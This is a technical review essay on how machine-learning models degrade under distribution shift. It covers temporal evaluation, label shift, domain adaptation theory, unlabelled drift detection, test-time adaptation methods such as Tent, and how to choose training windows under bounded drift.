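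The radiotherapy data in *General versus site specific quantile random forest models* (Rahman, Kaliel and colleagues, 2026) was stable. Before treating a patient, a hospital in Toronto delivers the planned treatment to a measuring device and records the "passing rate", the share of measurement points where the dose is close enough to the plan. Across 13,213 plans from 2013 to 2024, the average passing rate changed by −0.001 percentage points a year, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A model's cautious predictions of the passing rate and a measure of plan complexity were just as flat.

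Rahman and colleagues showed that the data was stable, but did not test how a model from 2013 would have done in 2024. They split the plans into training and test sets at random, so the model had seen examples from the whole period. A flat trend line could also hide a change that later reversed. The data probably stayed stable because the department used the same two measuring devices, the same analysis software and the same pass criterion for 11 years, and calibrated the devices every day. Few people who run a model on social-media posts have that much control over their inputs.

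### The 91% figure

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, also looked for data without dramatic changes, and found that most models got worse on it anyway. They combined four types of model (ridge regression, random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network) with 32 datasets: two on weather in Basel, four on waiting times in hospital departments, 15 on flight delays at US airports and 11 on share prices. For each of the 128 pairs, they simulated 20,000 deployments. In each one, they picked a random date t₀, trained a model on the year before it, and tested the model on data from dT days later. They then computed the relative error

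E_rel(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀)

where MSE is the mean squared error. A value of 2 means that the error has doubled since training. They report that performance degraded over time in 91% of the pairs.

Vela and colleagues found degradation in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset they tested. They trained the models for the experiment and simulated their use on historical data, and they counted even slow, modest increases in error as degradation. People often misquote the result as "91% of machine-learning models fail in production". The figure is also weak evidence of how common degradation is elsewhere, because the combinations were hand-picked and airports and share prices made up 26 of the 32 datasets.

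The patterns of error are more informative than the percentage. In some pairs, the error rose gradually, no faster than linearly. In others, it stayed low for a long time and then rose sharply. One neural network was accurate for about a year before this happened, while ridge regression stayed accurate on the same data. In a third pattern, which is harder to notice, the typical error stayed low but the spread grew, so the model was sometimes very wrong. Errors could also rise and fall with the seasons. On the weather data, these swings were larger for a neural network trained on three months of data than for one trained on a full year.

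Vela and colleagues argue from this that "AI aging" is a separate phenomenon, which drift can trigger but not fully explain. They are right that drift alone doesn't determine which models break, as the ridge regression shows. But aging can't happen without distribution shift. A frozen model's expected error depends only on the model and on P(x,y), so if that error changes, the joint distribution has changed too. Vela and colleagues ruled out abrupt changes in the quantity they were predicting, but a distribution can shift in many other ways. A model can therefore get worse even when a chart of its data shows no obvious change.

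### Splitting by date

*Wild-Time* (2022) is a benchmark of six prediction tasks on dated data, including news articles, patient records and the Yearbook portraits. On all six, models were much less accurate on data from after the training period than on data from within it. The benchmark also compares 13 training methods, many of them designed to make models robust to change or to help them learn continually. None was consistently better than ordinary training, which minimises the average error on all past data.

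Jeong, Johari and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, report accuracy on Yearbook, where models learn from portraits up to 1970 and then classify later ones. Ordinary training reached 80.9%, and ten alternatives ranged from 75.3% to 81.9%. They then retrained each model's final layer, weighting some past years more than others. A year's weight combines an equal share for every year, a bonus for the most recent one, and a fading weight like the one used in passive adaptation. This improved 10 of the 11 methods and raised ordinary training to 84.0%, a modest gain of about three points from retraining only one layer.

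The size of a loss also depends on the task, even when the data come from the same archive. Holzinger and Colletti cite a drop of roughly 20% on the arXiv task in *Wild-Time*, but found a drop of about three points in their own test on arXiv papers. In the *Wild-Time* task, a model chooses among 172 categories from a paper's title alone, while in theirs it chooses among seven and also sees the abstract.

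Many evaluations don't measure how much accuracy a model loses as its data shifts, because they mix old and new data in both the training and test sets. Published classifiers for Android malware had F1 scores of up to 0.99, but researchers had often split their apps at random. A classifier could therefore learn from malware that appeared after the apps it was tested on. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2019) re-tested three classifiers on about 129,000 apps from three years, always training on older apps and testing on newer ones, and found that the usual experiments had inflated the results.

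They identified a second source of inflation, a form of the strong-signal assumption. Test sets often contained far more malware than real app stores do. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of harmless apps. If half of all apps are malware, its F1 score is 0.92. If one in ten is malware, the same classifier scores 0.77, because false alarms make up a third of the apps it flags.

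A random split is fair when the cases a model will check come from the same period as its training data. *Beyond IID* gives the example of searching past card transactions for fraud that investigators missed. Someone who wants to use the same transactions to block fraud as it happens needs a split by date.

### A sepsis model in a new hospital

People often cite a sepsis model from Epic Systems, a maker of hospital-record software, as an example of a model that failed after deployment. Hundreds of US hospitals used it to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. The 2021 study measured the probability that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random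 patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure. Epic had reported scores between 0.76 and 0.83, but the model scored 0.63 at Michigan. At the alert level examined in the study, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all stays.

Distribution shift may explain some of this. Epic developed the model on records from three other health systems between 2013 and 2015, so both the hospital and the years were different. But the Michigan team also defined sepsis differently from Epic. Formally, that is distribution shift too, because the same patient record can now have a different correct label, which changes P(y|x) even if nothing about the patients has changed. Epic's own figures may also have been too optimistic from the start.

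Separating these explanations would require scoring the model on its original hospitals with Michigan's definition of sepsis, and training a new model on Michigan's data. If the new model also scored 0.63, the problem would be that sepsis at Michigan is hard to predict from these records. The study is good evidence that a hospital should test a model on its own patients before relying on it, but weak evidence of a model decaying over time.

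### Harder data or a staler model?

The same ambiguity affects any falling score. In the Yearbook results, the large convolutional network trained on portraits up to 1944 scored 97.1% on that year and 80.2% on later years. The one trained on portraits up to 1978 scored 85.9% on that year and 91.4% on later years. The second model's score rose without the model improving, because the 1978 portraits were harder to classify than later ones, perhaps because male and female students had more similar hairstyles then.

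Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, propose metrics that separate the two effects. Let A(t,τ) be the accuracy at time τ of a model trained at time t. Their basic quantity, the Temporal Transfer Ratio, is

g(t,τ) = A(t,τ) / A(τ,τ)

Iovine and colleagues divide the old model's accuracy by that of an oracle, a model trained on data from the test period itself. This distinguishes a stale model from hard data, because the oracle also does badly when the data is hard. They cap the ratio at 1 when the old model beats the oracle. Thomas and colleagues make the same comparison for language models but subtract instead of dividing.

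The Temporal Adaptation Score extends this over several periods. It divides the old model's average accuracy over the next n periods by the oracles' average over the same periods. For one model on Yearbook, accuracy around 1970 was 99% in the training year and 77% afterwards. Its Temporal Adaptation Score was about 90%, so the retrained oracles must have averaged only about 77/0.9 ≈ 86%. Retraining could therefore have recovered only about 9 of the 22 points lost, because the other 13 or so came from harder portraits.

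The correction can also make a model's decline look larger. On satellite images of land use, a continual-learning method called Synaptic Intelligence scored 30.8% in the training period and 26.8% afterwards, so it kept 87% of its accuracy. Its Temporal Adaptation Score was only 80%. This suggests that retrained models did better on the later images than on the earlier ones, and that the old model's accuracy fell less than it would have if the later images had not been easier.

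Two other metrics measure the loss in units of time. The Stability Horizon is the largest number of steps h for which g(t,t+h) is at least δ, a tolerance the user chooses. On the satellite images, a model that the researchers fine-tuned on each new year's data stayed within the tolerance for an average of 5.1 years after they stopped updating it. But they set δ at 0.6, so a model counted as reliable even when it had lost 40% of the accuracy that retraining would have given, which is presumably too lenient for a hospital.

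The Drift Horizon is meant to show when a decline becomes statistically evident. It keeps a running total, starting from S₀ = 0:

S_h = max(0, S_{h−1} + |A(t,t+h) − A(t,t)| − ε)

Each step adds to a running total the change in accuracy since training, minus a small allowance ε for random variation. The horizon is the first step at which the total exceeds a threshold λ. For example, if ε = 0.02, λ = 0.15 and accuracy stays 7 points below its starting level, the total grows by 0.05 a year and exceeds λ in the fourth year.

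Unlike the other metrics, the Drift Horizon can't distinguish a stale model from harder data, because it compares the model with its own starting accuracy rather than with the oracle. It also uses the absolute value of the change, so even an improvement counts as drift. Iovine and colleagues found a Drift Horizon of about six years for all the methods on the satellite images, and interpreted this as a common limit beyond which adaptation stops working. But they could follow each model for only six years, and they recorded a 7 if it didn't cross the threshold in that time. Eight of the ten values for the fine-tuned model are 7s, so its average mostly reflects when the observations stopped.

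The Temporal Adaptation Score has weaknesses too. It doesn't subtract the accuracy a model would get by guessing, so in the Yearbook example a coin toss would score 50/86, or 58%. The model that scored 90% had kept only about three-quarters of the retrained models' advantage over chance. The score can also be too high when a period has few examples, because an oracle trained on that period alone will do badly even if the data is easy.

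All these metrics require correct labels from the later period, and the two that use the oracle also require a retrained model. A team that has both can just deploy the retrained model. The metrics are therefore more useful for comparing methods on historical data than for deciding whether a model needs retraining now.

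## Can the type and direction of drift be known without labels?

The type and direction of drift generally can't be known without labels. Unlabelled data shows how P(x) is changing, but P(y|x) can change while P(x) stays the same. For example, if a hospital adopts a new definition of sepsis, the correct labels change even though the patient records look the same. The model's outputs can't be used to detect such a change either. A frozen model computes its predictions and confidence from the inputs, so if the distribution of inputs stays the same, the distribution of outputs does too.

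Even when P(x) does change, the same change can have several explanations, and they may call for opposite responses.

### An outbreak or a vaccine

A hypothetical screening model looks for an infection in blood-test results. It flags 80% of infected people (a recall of 0.8) and clears 90% of healthy people (a specificity of 0.9). At first, 10% of the people tested are infected, and the model flags 17% of everyone tested. Then the share it flags rises to 31%, and nobody has yet confirmed who is infected.

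There may be an outbreak. That would be label shift, because 30% of people would now be infected, but blood tests would look the same as before within the infected group and within the healthy group.

Alternatively, a new vaccine may have caused real drift without label shift. Still only 10% of people are infected, but 200 of every 900 healthy people have had the vaccine, which makes their blood tests look just like those of infected people. Specificity has therefore dropped to about 0.74.

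| Per 1,000 people | Before | Outbreak | Vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected | 100 | 300 | 100 |
| Flagged and infected | 80 | 240 | 80 |
| Flagged but healthy | 90 | 70 | 230 |
| All flagged | 170 | 310 | 310 |
| Chance that a flagged person is infected | 47% | 77% | 26% |

In an outbreak, the clinic should trust the model's alarms more and prepare to treat more patients. After the vaccine, it should trust the alarms less, order a second test before treating anyone, and retrain the model, ideally with vaccination status as an extra input.

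The blood tests can't show which response is right, because either way 300 of every 1,000 look like those of infected people and 700 look like those of unvaccinated healthy people. P(x) is identical in both cases, so collecting more blood tests doesn't help.

### Correcting for label shift

The usual correction for label shift starts from the share of people flagged, q. Let r be the model's recall, f the share of healthy people it wrongly flags, and π the share of people who are infected. Then q = rπ + f(1 − π), which rearranges to

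π = (q − f)/(r − f) = (0.31 − 0.1)/(0.8 − 0.1) = 0.3

The correction then multiplies each person's odds of infection by the ratio of the new overall odds to the old, which here is (0.3/0.7)/(0.1/0.9), or about 3.9. Someone whose blood test used to mean a 30% chance of infection now gets 62%.

If there is an outbreak, both numbers are right. If there is a vaccine, the infected share is still 10% and the same blood test result now means a 21% chance of infection, so the correction has raised the probability when it should have lowered it.

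Label shift can be checked by repeating the estimate with several alarm thresholds, each with its own recall and false-alarm rate. Under pure label shift, all the estimates of π should agree, apart from random error. If they disagree, something else has changed. Agreement doesn't prove label shift, however, because the estimates would also agree after the vaccine. Other real changes rarely resemble label shift this closely, so the check will sometimes rule it out, but it won't identify what happened instead.

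The clinic could tell the two cases apart with a few labels. If it gives a definitive test to 20 flagged people chosen at random, it should find 15 or 16 infections in an outbreak and about five after the vaccine.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Domain adaptation is the task of building a model for one distribution, the target, from labelled data that comes from another distribution, the source, plus unlabelled data from the target. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examined three assumptions that might make success certain:

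- Covariate shift: P(y|x) is the same in both distributions.
- Similar inputs: the two versions of P(x) are close together.
- A good joint model: some single model of the chosen type has a low error on both distributions.

Covariate shift plus either one of the other assumptions is provably not enough for any method that sees no labels from the target.

One of their examples uses the whole numbers from 0 to 11 on a line. The training data consists of the odd numbers, all labelled negative. In deployment, the model is applied to the even numbers, which are all positive. No number appears in both sets, so P(y|x) doesn't change for any x, and covariate shift holds. The odd and even numbers are also spread over the line in nearly the same way, and with more points the two sets become as similar as one likes. If the model has to be a single cut-off, with positives below it and negatives above,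 any cut-off that is perfect on the training data is wrong on at least five of the six even numbers.

The example works because no input occurs in both training and use, even though the alternating labels look contrived, since real neighbours usually share a label. Such a lack of overlap is common. Two social-media posts, for instance, rarely have exactly the same text. Ben-David and colleagues point out that when there are far more possible inputs than examples, almost any pattern of labels is consistent with covariate shift, so the assumption rules out very little.

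The standard upper bound on a model's error shows what is missing:

error in use ≤ error in training + d/2 + λ

Here d measures the distance between the two input distributions, and λ is the lowest total error that any single model of the chosen type can achieve on both. The designer can estimate d from unlabelled data, but estimating λ requires labels from the period of use, which the designer doesn't have. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) concludes that a small d and a small λ are together sufficient, and that also assuming covariate shift adds nothing.

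The theorems also weaken the case for a popular remedy, reweighting the training examples to resemble the new inputs. If the new posts are longer, for example, long posts in the training data get more weight. Ben-David and colleagues showed that reweighting can greatly improve the model on one task and badly damage it on another, even when the two tasks look identical from the available data.

These results rule out a guarantee, but a method without one may still work well. Ben-David and colleagues write that domain adaptation clearly works in practice. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, Ben-David and Urner show that even under very strong assumptions, the amount of data needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, though, most of that data can be unlabelled, so unlabelled data from the target provably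 helps.

### Where real drift is common

How much this matters in practice depends on how often P(y|x) changes. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), covariate shift dominates in computer vision because people label pictures consistently, so a cat photographed in fog is still labeled a cat. Real drift is common in tables, however, because they leave out variables that affect the label. A census table might list a person's age, job and schooling but not local wage levels, so the same row could point to a high income in one state and a low one in another.

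The 2024 paper states this as background to its experiments, which cover 7,650 pairs of training and test locations from three real tabular datasets. A change over time in one location could behave differently from these differences between locations. But the same reasoning applies, because a variable missing from the table can change over time as easily as it can differ between locations. Fraud, credit and medical-risk models mostly use tabular data, so the people who run them have the least reason to assume covariate shift.

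Text seems to fall somewhere in between, since the radiology reports kept their meaning for years and the landslide posts did not.

### Detectors that need no labels

A two-sample test checks whether a reference window of older inputs and a window of recent ones could have come from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one feature at a time, such as post length. For every possible length, it computes the share of posts in each window at or below that length, then takes the largest gap between the two shares. Other tests use distances that handle many features at once, such as the earth mover's distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one set of points into the other.

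The American Express paper *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) states that tests without labels can detect virtual drift, or a mixture of virtual and real drift, but never real drift alone. This is why the input-only detector ABCD(X) missed the class swaps in the 2026 benchmark.

Another limit is computing time, which for the earth mover's distance grows with the cube of the number of points. This is a serious problem for a payments company. Tan and colleagues therefore split the data into batches. They measure the distance from each batch of training data to a batch of reference data and to a batch of new data, then use a t-test to check whether the two distances differ on average. For 5,000 points in 50 batches of 100, this cuts the main part of the computing time by a factor of 2,500. They tested the method on simulated data. Like ADWIN's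 guarantee, it assumes independence, which social-media posts lack.

False alarms have two sources, and the first is chance. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate that runs once a day will raise about 18 false alarms a year on a stable stream. Testing each of 100 independent features at that rate would produce at least one false alarm on almost every run. Designers therefore make each test stricter, which also makes real changes harder to detect.

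The other source is harmless change, which tests flag more readily as the amount of data grows. With 1,000 posts in each window, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs a gap of about 6 percentage points to raise an alarm at the 5% level. With 100,000 posts in each, a gap of 0.6 points is enough. The distribution really has changed, but a change that small may not affect the model's performance. In the fracture study by Hu and colleagues, for example, the inputs changed but the model's performance held up, so a sensitive input detector would have prompted unnecessary retraining.

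Margin density is the share of inputs near the model's decision boundary, where the model is least certain. Monitoring it is an attempt to detect drift while ignoring harmless changes. Suppose 10% of posts normally get a relevance score between 0.4 and 0.6, and one day 25% do. The filter is now uncertain about more posts, so its error rate has probably risen. If posts merely get longer and the filter still scores them near 0 or 1, margin density stays the same and doesn't trigger an alarm.

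Margin density misses high-confidence errors. A filter that gave "Huge landslide in Ohio" a score of 0.98 in July gives it the same score in November. Since the score depends only on the input, margin density is also the same during the outbreak and after the vaccine. An alarm from any of these detectors is best treated as a reason to label some data.

### Can the direction be extrapolated?

A designer who can't observe the current drift might still predict it from past drift. If a model's parameters have moved steadily in one direction each month, they may move a little further in that direction next month.

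Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tested this idea on six tasks: predicting the text of news articles, summarising them, tagging news stories, sorting academic papers into categories, classifying land use in satellite images, and the Yearbook portraits. At each date, a method had only the saved parameters of past models, θ₁ to θ_t, and had to produce a model for the future. There was plenty to gain. In news summarisation, a model trained on old articles had about 30% higher perplexity on later months than one adapted to more recent data. (Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text.)

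They compared the latest model, θ_t, with three main alternatives:

- Averaging combines the parameters of past models, sometimes with more weight on recent ones.
- Downscaling multiplies all the latest parameters by a number between 0 and 1, which is meant to make the model less confident.
- Extrapolation continues the latest change, θ_t + α(θ_t − θ_{t−1}), where α = 1 repeats the last step in full.

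None of them reliably beat the latest model. Averaging usually hurt performance, probably because the older parameters reflected outdated data. Downscaling helped on the two news-text generation tasks but did poorly on the other four. Extrapolation did worse than the latest model. On those four tasks, Madaan and colleagues also compared several established methods for robust and continual learning, and none was consistently best.

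In the most telling test, Madaan and colleagues gave extrapolation an unfair advantage by choosing α for the summarisation task using data from the future, which no deployed system would have. The best value was often below 1, and sometimes negative. When α was negative, the best forecast for the coming months moved in the opposite direction to the last change, so the last change didn't predict even the direction of the next one.

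This is a hard test for extrapolation because a network's parameters are difficult to forecast. Two networks can behave identically with very different parameters, so the difference between the parameters of two separately trained models may be meaningless. Madaan and colleagues reduced this problem by starting each model from the previous one, which helped every method, but extending a straight line through millions of parameters is still a crude way to forecast them. Earlier work on Time Vectors reported successful extrapolation, but the method used unlabelled future data, and labelled future data to choose its settings.

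The result also doesn't apply to drift that people understand, such as the yearly return of election posts. Madaan and colleagues similarly conclude that progress depends on finding reasonable assumptions about how the data changes rather than on new algorithms. Jeong and colleagues' modest gain on Yearbook fits this too, because they weighted past years without forecasting the direction of drift.

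### Test-time adaptation

Test-time adaptation updates a trained network on new inputs as they arrive, using neither labels nor a forecast of the drift. The best-known method is Tent, which Dequan Wang and colleagues published in 2021.

Tent changes only the network's normalisation layers. Such a layer takes each internal feature h, subtracts a mean μ, divides by a standard deviation σ, and then applies a learned scale γ and shift β:

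h′ = γ(h − μ)/σ + β

In the common version, batch normalisation, a deployed network uses the values of μ and σ from training. Tent works as follows:

1. A batch of unlabelled images arrives, and the method recomputes μ and σ from that batch.
2. The network outputs a probability p_c for each class c and each image.
3. The method computes the entropy of each prediction, −Σ p_c log p_c, and averages it over the batch.
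4. It adjusts γ and β slightly to reduce the average entropy, then moves on to the next batch.

Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. With two classes, a 60/40 prediction has an entropy of 0.67, a 90/10 prediction 0.33 and a 99/1 prediction 0.06. Tent minimizes entropy, so it trains the network to be more confident. This makes sense if blurring a photo mostly makes the network less confident in the right answer. But entropy is calculated without the correct label, so a wrong prediction has the same entropy as an equally confident right one. A network that assigned every image to one class with complete certainty would have an entropy of zero, the lowest possible.

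Recomputing μ and σ also requires the batch to be a fair sample of the new distribution, so it must be large and have a balanced mix of classes. Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and 0 for dogs. In a batch of only cats, the mean is 1, and subtracting it leaves 0 for every image. A batch of only dogs also gives 0, so the layer erases the difference between cats and dogs. The batch should also contain only one kind of shift, because statistics averaged over foggy and noisy images describe neither kind accurately.

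Even a perfect sample does not guarantee that adaptation will work. *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (2021) shows that matching feature statistics during use can fail under covariate shift, even without label shift. One of its examples is adding a black border to images, which rarely changes the correct label.

### When it helps and when it harms

In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) tested Tent on CIFAR-10-C, which contains small photographs in ten classes with 15 types of artificial corruption, such as noise, blur and fog. Each type has five levels of severity, giving 75 conditions with 10,000 images each. They restarted from the original network for each condition and used batches of 200 images.

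Tent raised accuracy by 13.3 percentage points on average. The gain was 4 points at the mildest level and 25 at the most severe, where accuracy rose from 56.5% to 81.4%. Recomputing μ and σ without minimising entropy raised accuracy by 12.2 points, so the entropy step that defines Tent added only about one point.

Tent made the network less accurate in six of the 75 conditions, all mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus where the unadapted network was already at least 90% accurate. The losses were small, about one point for the mildest brightness change. Guha Majumdar and Saha also ran Tent for 256 batches without a reset, changing the type of corruption every 32 batches, and saw no collapse.

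These results are for Tent in nearly ideal conditions, with large batches and one corruption at a time. Two other papers removed those conditions. *GoTTA be Diverse* (Alhuwaider, Alsaedy and colleagues, 2026) also used CIFAR-10-C, but with skewed classes, similar images arriving together, and no reset between corruptions. *MixTTA* (Jung, Kim and Lee, 2026) used ImageNet-C, which applies the same types of corruption to photographs in 1,000 classes. All figures below are for the most severe corruptions.

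| Study | Stream | No adaptation | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guha Majumdar and Saha | Large batches, one corruption at a time | 56.5% | 81.4% |
| Alhuwaider and colleagues | Skewed classes, correlated images, no reset | 56.5% | 14.8% |
| Jung and colleagues | One corruption at a time | 31.6% | 51.2% |
| Jung and colleagues | Heavily skewed classes | 31.5% | 52.3% |
| Jung and colleagues | One image at a time | 31.6% | 51.0% |
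| Jung and colleagues | All 15 corruptions mixed together | 31.6% | 16.2% |

The two CIFAR-10-C experiments used the same type of network, with the same accuracy before adaptation. Tent raised accuracy by 25 points on one stream and lowered it by 42 on the other, to little better than guessing among ten classes. Testing Tent only on the first stream would have given no warning of the failure on the second.

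Skewed classes and single images did no harm on average in Jung and colleagues' tests. Their network uses layer normalisation, which computes μ and σ from each image separately and so doesn't need a representative batch. Mixed corruptions still halved its accuracy. Even without mixing, Tent's accuracy on snowy images fell from 15.9% to 10.2% when classes were skewed. Changing the type of normalisation therefore removes some of Tent's assumptions, but Tent can still become confidently wrong.

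### Repairs from 2026

Alhuwaider and colleagues changed which images the network adapts to by keeping a memory of 32 past images, balanced between the predicted classes and chosen to be unlike each other. With their best version of this memory, the method that only recomputes μ and σ rose from 24.8% to 76.1%. Most of that gain came from having a memory at all, since keeping the latest 32 images gave 72.6%. With a memory of 64, the advantage over simpler class-balanced memories disappeared. No memory of either size brought Tent above 20%, so better samples don't fix the entropy step.

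Tent scales each feature separately, but corruption also changes how features vary together. MixTTA, a method from Jung and colleagues, lets the network also adjust a small matrix that mixes features. It weakens whichever direction of change is starting to dominate, because that is how collapse begins. On the mixed corruptions, MixTTA raised Tent's accuracy from 16.2% to 26.9%, which is still worse than leaving the network alone. It worked better when added to newer methods that already filter out unreliable images, such as DeYO, which rose from 59.7% to 62.5%. But when the network could adjust a full matrix instead of a small one, accuracy fell to 0.1%, the same as guessing.

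Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *The Batch Size Can Be One*, dropped entropy as the training target. Before any new data arrives, their method, OriTTA, uses the original network to compute an ideal position for each class among the network's internal features. It then processes one image at a time. If the image's features already lie near the ideal position of the predicted class, OriTTA adjusts the network to bring them closer. Otherwise, it makes no direct update from that image. It also stores one example per predicted class and regularly reclassifies these examples. If more than a quarter of them end up in a single class, it treats the network as collapsing and restores the original.

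Hwang and colleagues ran each method through all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions in sequence, one image at a time. Tent averaged 1.3% accuracy, the best earlier method 27.3% and OriTTA 40.8%. They also repeated the fog test 100 times with different random orders. Tent collapsed to below 5% accuracy every time. Three of the newer methods collapsed in 33% to 66% of runs, so a team that tried one of them only once could easily have missed the problem. OriTTA and two older methods, EATA and SAR, never collapsed.

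Restoring the original network at the start of each corruption improved OriTTA's result further, to 49.6%. But this requires knowing when one corruption ends and the next begins, which is part of the known-drift assumption. The collapse check also depends on having many classes. In a two-class filter, even a perfect model puts half of the stored examples in each class, so the published threshold would trigger a reset at every check.

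All these benchmarks use corruptions that don't change the correct label, so they test adaptation only under virtual drift. For the screening model, the blood tests are the same in the outbreak and after the vaccine, so any method that adapts to the blood tests alone would produce the same updated model in both cases. That model's probabilities would be wrong in at least one.

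## Can the size and speed of drift be bounded in advance?

In general, designers can only assume a limit on the size and speed of drift. They can estimate how fast a data stream changed last year, but that rate may not hold next year. Theorists have long assumed a limit anyway, because it determines how much old data a model should learn from.

### The best window for a known drift rate

Let Δ be the most the distribution can change from one item to the next. The classical theory measures this change by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under two distributions. If Δ = 0.0001, the share of posts that are irrelevant and contain the word "massive" can change by at most 0.01 percentage points per post, or 10 points over 1,000 posts.

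Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, trace this assumption to a 1992 paper by Peter Bartlett. For a model trained on the latest n items, it leads to the following bound, with constants dropped:

excess error ≤ √(d/n) + nΔ

The excess error is how much more often the model is wrong on current data than the best model of its type would be. The term √(d/n) is the statistical error, which comes from having too few examples. Here d is the VC dimension, which measures the complexity of a type of model as the largest number of points that such models can label in every possible way. For a linear classifier with nine input features, d = 10. The term nΔ is the drift error, which arises because the oldest item in the window may come from a distribution about nΔ away from the current one.

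A longer window reduces the statistical error and increases the drift error. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best length:

−½√d · n^(−3/2) + Δ = 0, so n = (d/(4Δ²))^(1/3)

With this n, the bound is about 1.9(dΔ)^(1/3). For d = 10 and Δ = 0.0001, the best window is about 630 items and the bound is 0.19. Because of the cube root, drift has to be eight times slower to halve the bound. Apart from constant factors, no method can guarantee a better bound from this assumption alone.

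The table shows what happens if a designer assumes Δ = 0.0001, and so keeps 630 items, but the true rate is different.

| True Δ | Bound with 630 items | Best window | Bound with best window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.13 | 2,924 | 0.09 |
| 0.0001 | 0.19 | 630 | 0.19 |
| 0.001 | 0.76 | 136 | 0.41 |

Underestimating the drift does more damage here than overestimating it, so a cautious designer might assume a large Δ, though this wastes data if the stream turns out to be stable. With no drift and 100,000 past items, using all of them could give a bound of 0.01, while a window of 630 items gives 0.13.

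A per-step limit also works poorly for abrupt drift. If a meme changes the correct label of 30% of posts overnight, Δ must be at least 0.3 to cover that one step. The bound is then above 1, which makes it useless because no error rate can exceed 1.

### Measuring the rate from past data

Δ is hard to estimate from the stream's history because each item may come from its own distribution, and one item reveals very little about that distribution. Estimating the distribution requires pooling neighbouring items, which blurs the change between them.

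*The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) shows how the measured size of drift depends on where the designer cuts the stream. In its example, a stream's average rises steadily from 0 to 10 over 100 time steps. If the designer cuts the stream in the middle, the two halves average about 2.5 and 7.5, a difference of only half the actual drift. A cut near the start describes the old distribution well but mixes the new one with earlier values, and a cut near the end does the reverse. Webb and colleagues' measures of drift magnitude, duration and rate have the same problem, because they also depend on which items the designer groups together.

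If labels are plentiful, measuring the drift may be unnecessary. Gower-Winter and colleagues compared models with and without drift detectors on 11 real or partly real data streams. Ordinary batch methods, including a random forest retrained every 50 items whether or not anything had changed, often did better than models that used a detector. But every method in this comparison received the correct label immediately after each prediction.

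### Choosing a window without knowing the rate

Mazzetto and Upfal found a way to choose the window without estimating Δ. Their method asks only whether a longer window would help:

1. Start with the latest item, so the window length r is 1.
2. For every model of the chosen type, compare its error rate on the latest r items with its error rate on the latest 2r, and take the largest difference.
3. If that difference is at most four times the statistical error for r items, double the window and repeat step 2.
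4. If the difference is larger, or there is too little data to double again, stop and train on the latest r items.

Doubling the window cuts the statistical error by about 29%. The extra drift error can't exceed the difference between the distributions of the two windows, which step 2 estimates. The longer window is therefore safe when this difference is small. If it is large, the distribution has changed substantially somewhere in the last 2r items, so any longer window might increase the model's error.

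The resulting error is within a constant factor of the bound for the best window. If there is no drift, the method will very probably keep doubling the window until it covers more than half of the data. It can also do better than a designer who knows Δ exactly and sets the window with the classical formula. Suppose the correct labels in two small regions keep flipping back and forth, so the distribution moves by Δ at every step but never gets further than Δ from where it is now. In the terms of Webb and colleagues, this drift has a long path length but a small magnitude. The classical formula gives a short window because the distribution keeps moving, while the adaptive method can safely use a much longer one.

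The constant factor still matters in practice. The difference in step 2 can never exceed 0.5, because the longer window contains the shorter one. If d = 10 and the statistical error is √(d/r), the threshold of 4√(10/r) stays above 0.5 until r passes 640. Since r doubles each time, the method can't stop before 1,024 items, even if every label has just been reversed. The best window for the fastest drift in the table was only 136 items. The theorem gives the right rate of improvement, but someone using the method on a short stream would want a less cautious threshold.

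The method also assumes independent items and needs a correct label for each one. Step 2 is computationally hard for many types of model, because it requires finding the best possible classifier on data where half of the labels have been flipped. Some past data must also remain informative. If only 50 posts have arrived since an abrupt change, a window limited to them has a statistical error of √(10/50), or about 0.45, and a longer window mixes in outdated posts. Mazzetto and Upfal prove that no other method can do substantially better in the worst case. The method's window always runs back from the present without gaps, so it can't skip the summer to reuse last November's election posts.

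Later work removes some of these limits. Baby, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift*, use wavelets, which split a sequence into an overall average and a set of differences between neighbouring blocks of various lengths. Shrinking the differences and setting the small ones to zero removes much of the noise, and the last value of the cleaned sequence estimates the present value. Their method achieves a similar guarantee with one training run, whereas Mazzetto and Upfal's may need about 20 for a million items. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference under Unknown Temporal Drift* (2024) adapts the window for a model that outputs a range of likely answers. Again, the best window is proportional to Δ^(−2/3) and the error to Δ^(1/3), and the method comes close to both without knowing Δ.

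*An Adaptive Method for Weak Supervision with Drifting Data* (Mazzetto, Esfandiarpoor and colleagues, 2023) shows how to choose a window even without correct labels, by tracking how often several imperfect labellers agree. Two labellers that are each right 90% of the time, and make independent errors, agree on 82% of items. If one drops to 70%, they agree on only 66%. With at least three labellers, the accuracy of each can be worked out from how often they agree, provided that they are all better than chance. In a landslide filter, though, the errors are unlikely to be independent. Labellers that all rely on the word "landslide" will be wrong about the same election posts, and will agree with each other as often as before.

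### Following drift in small steps

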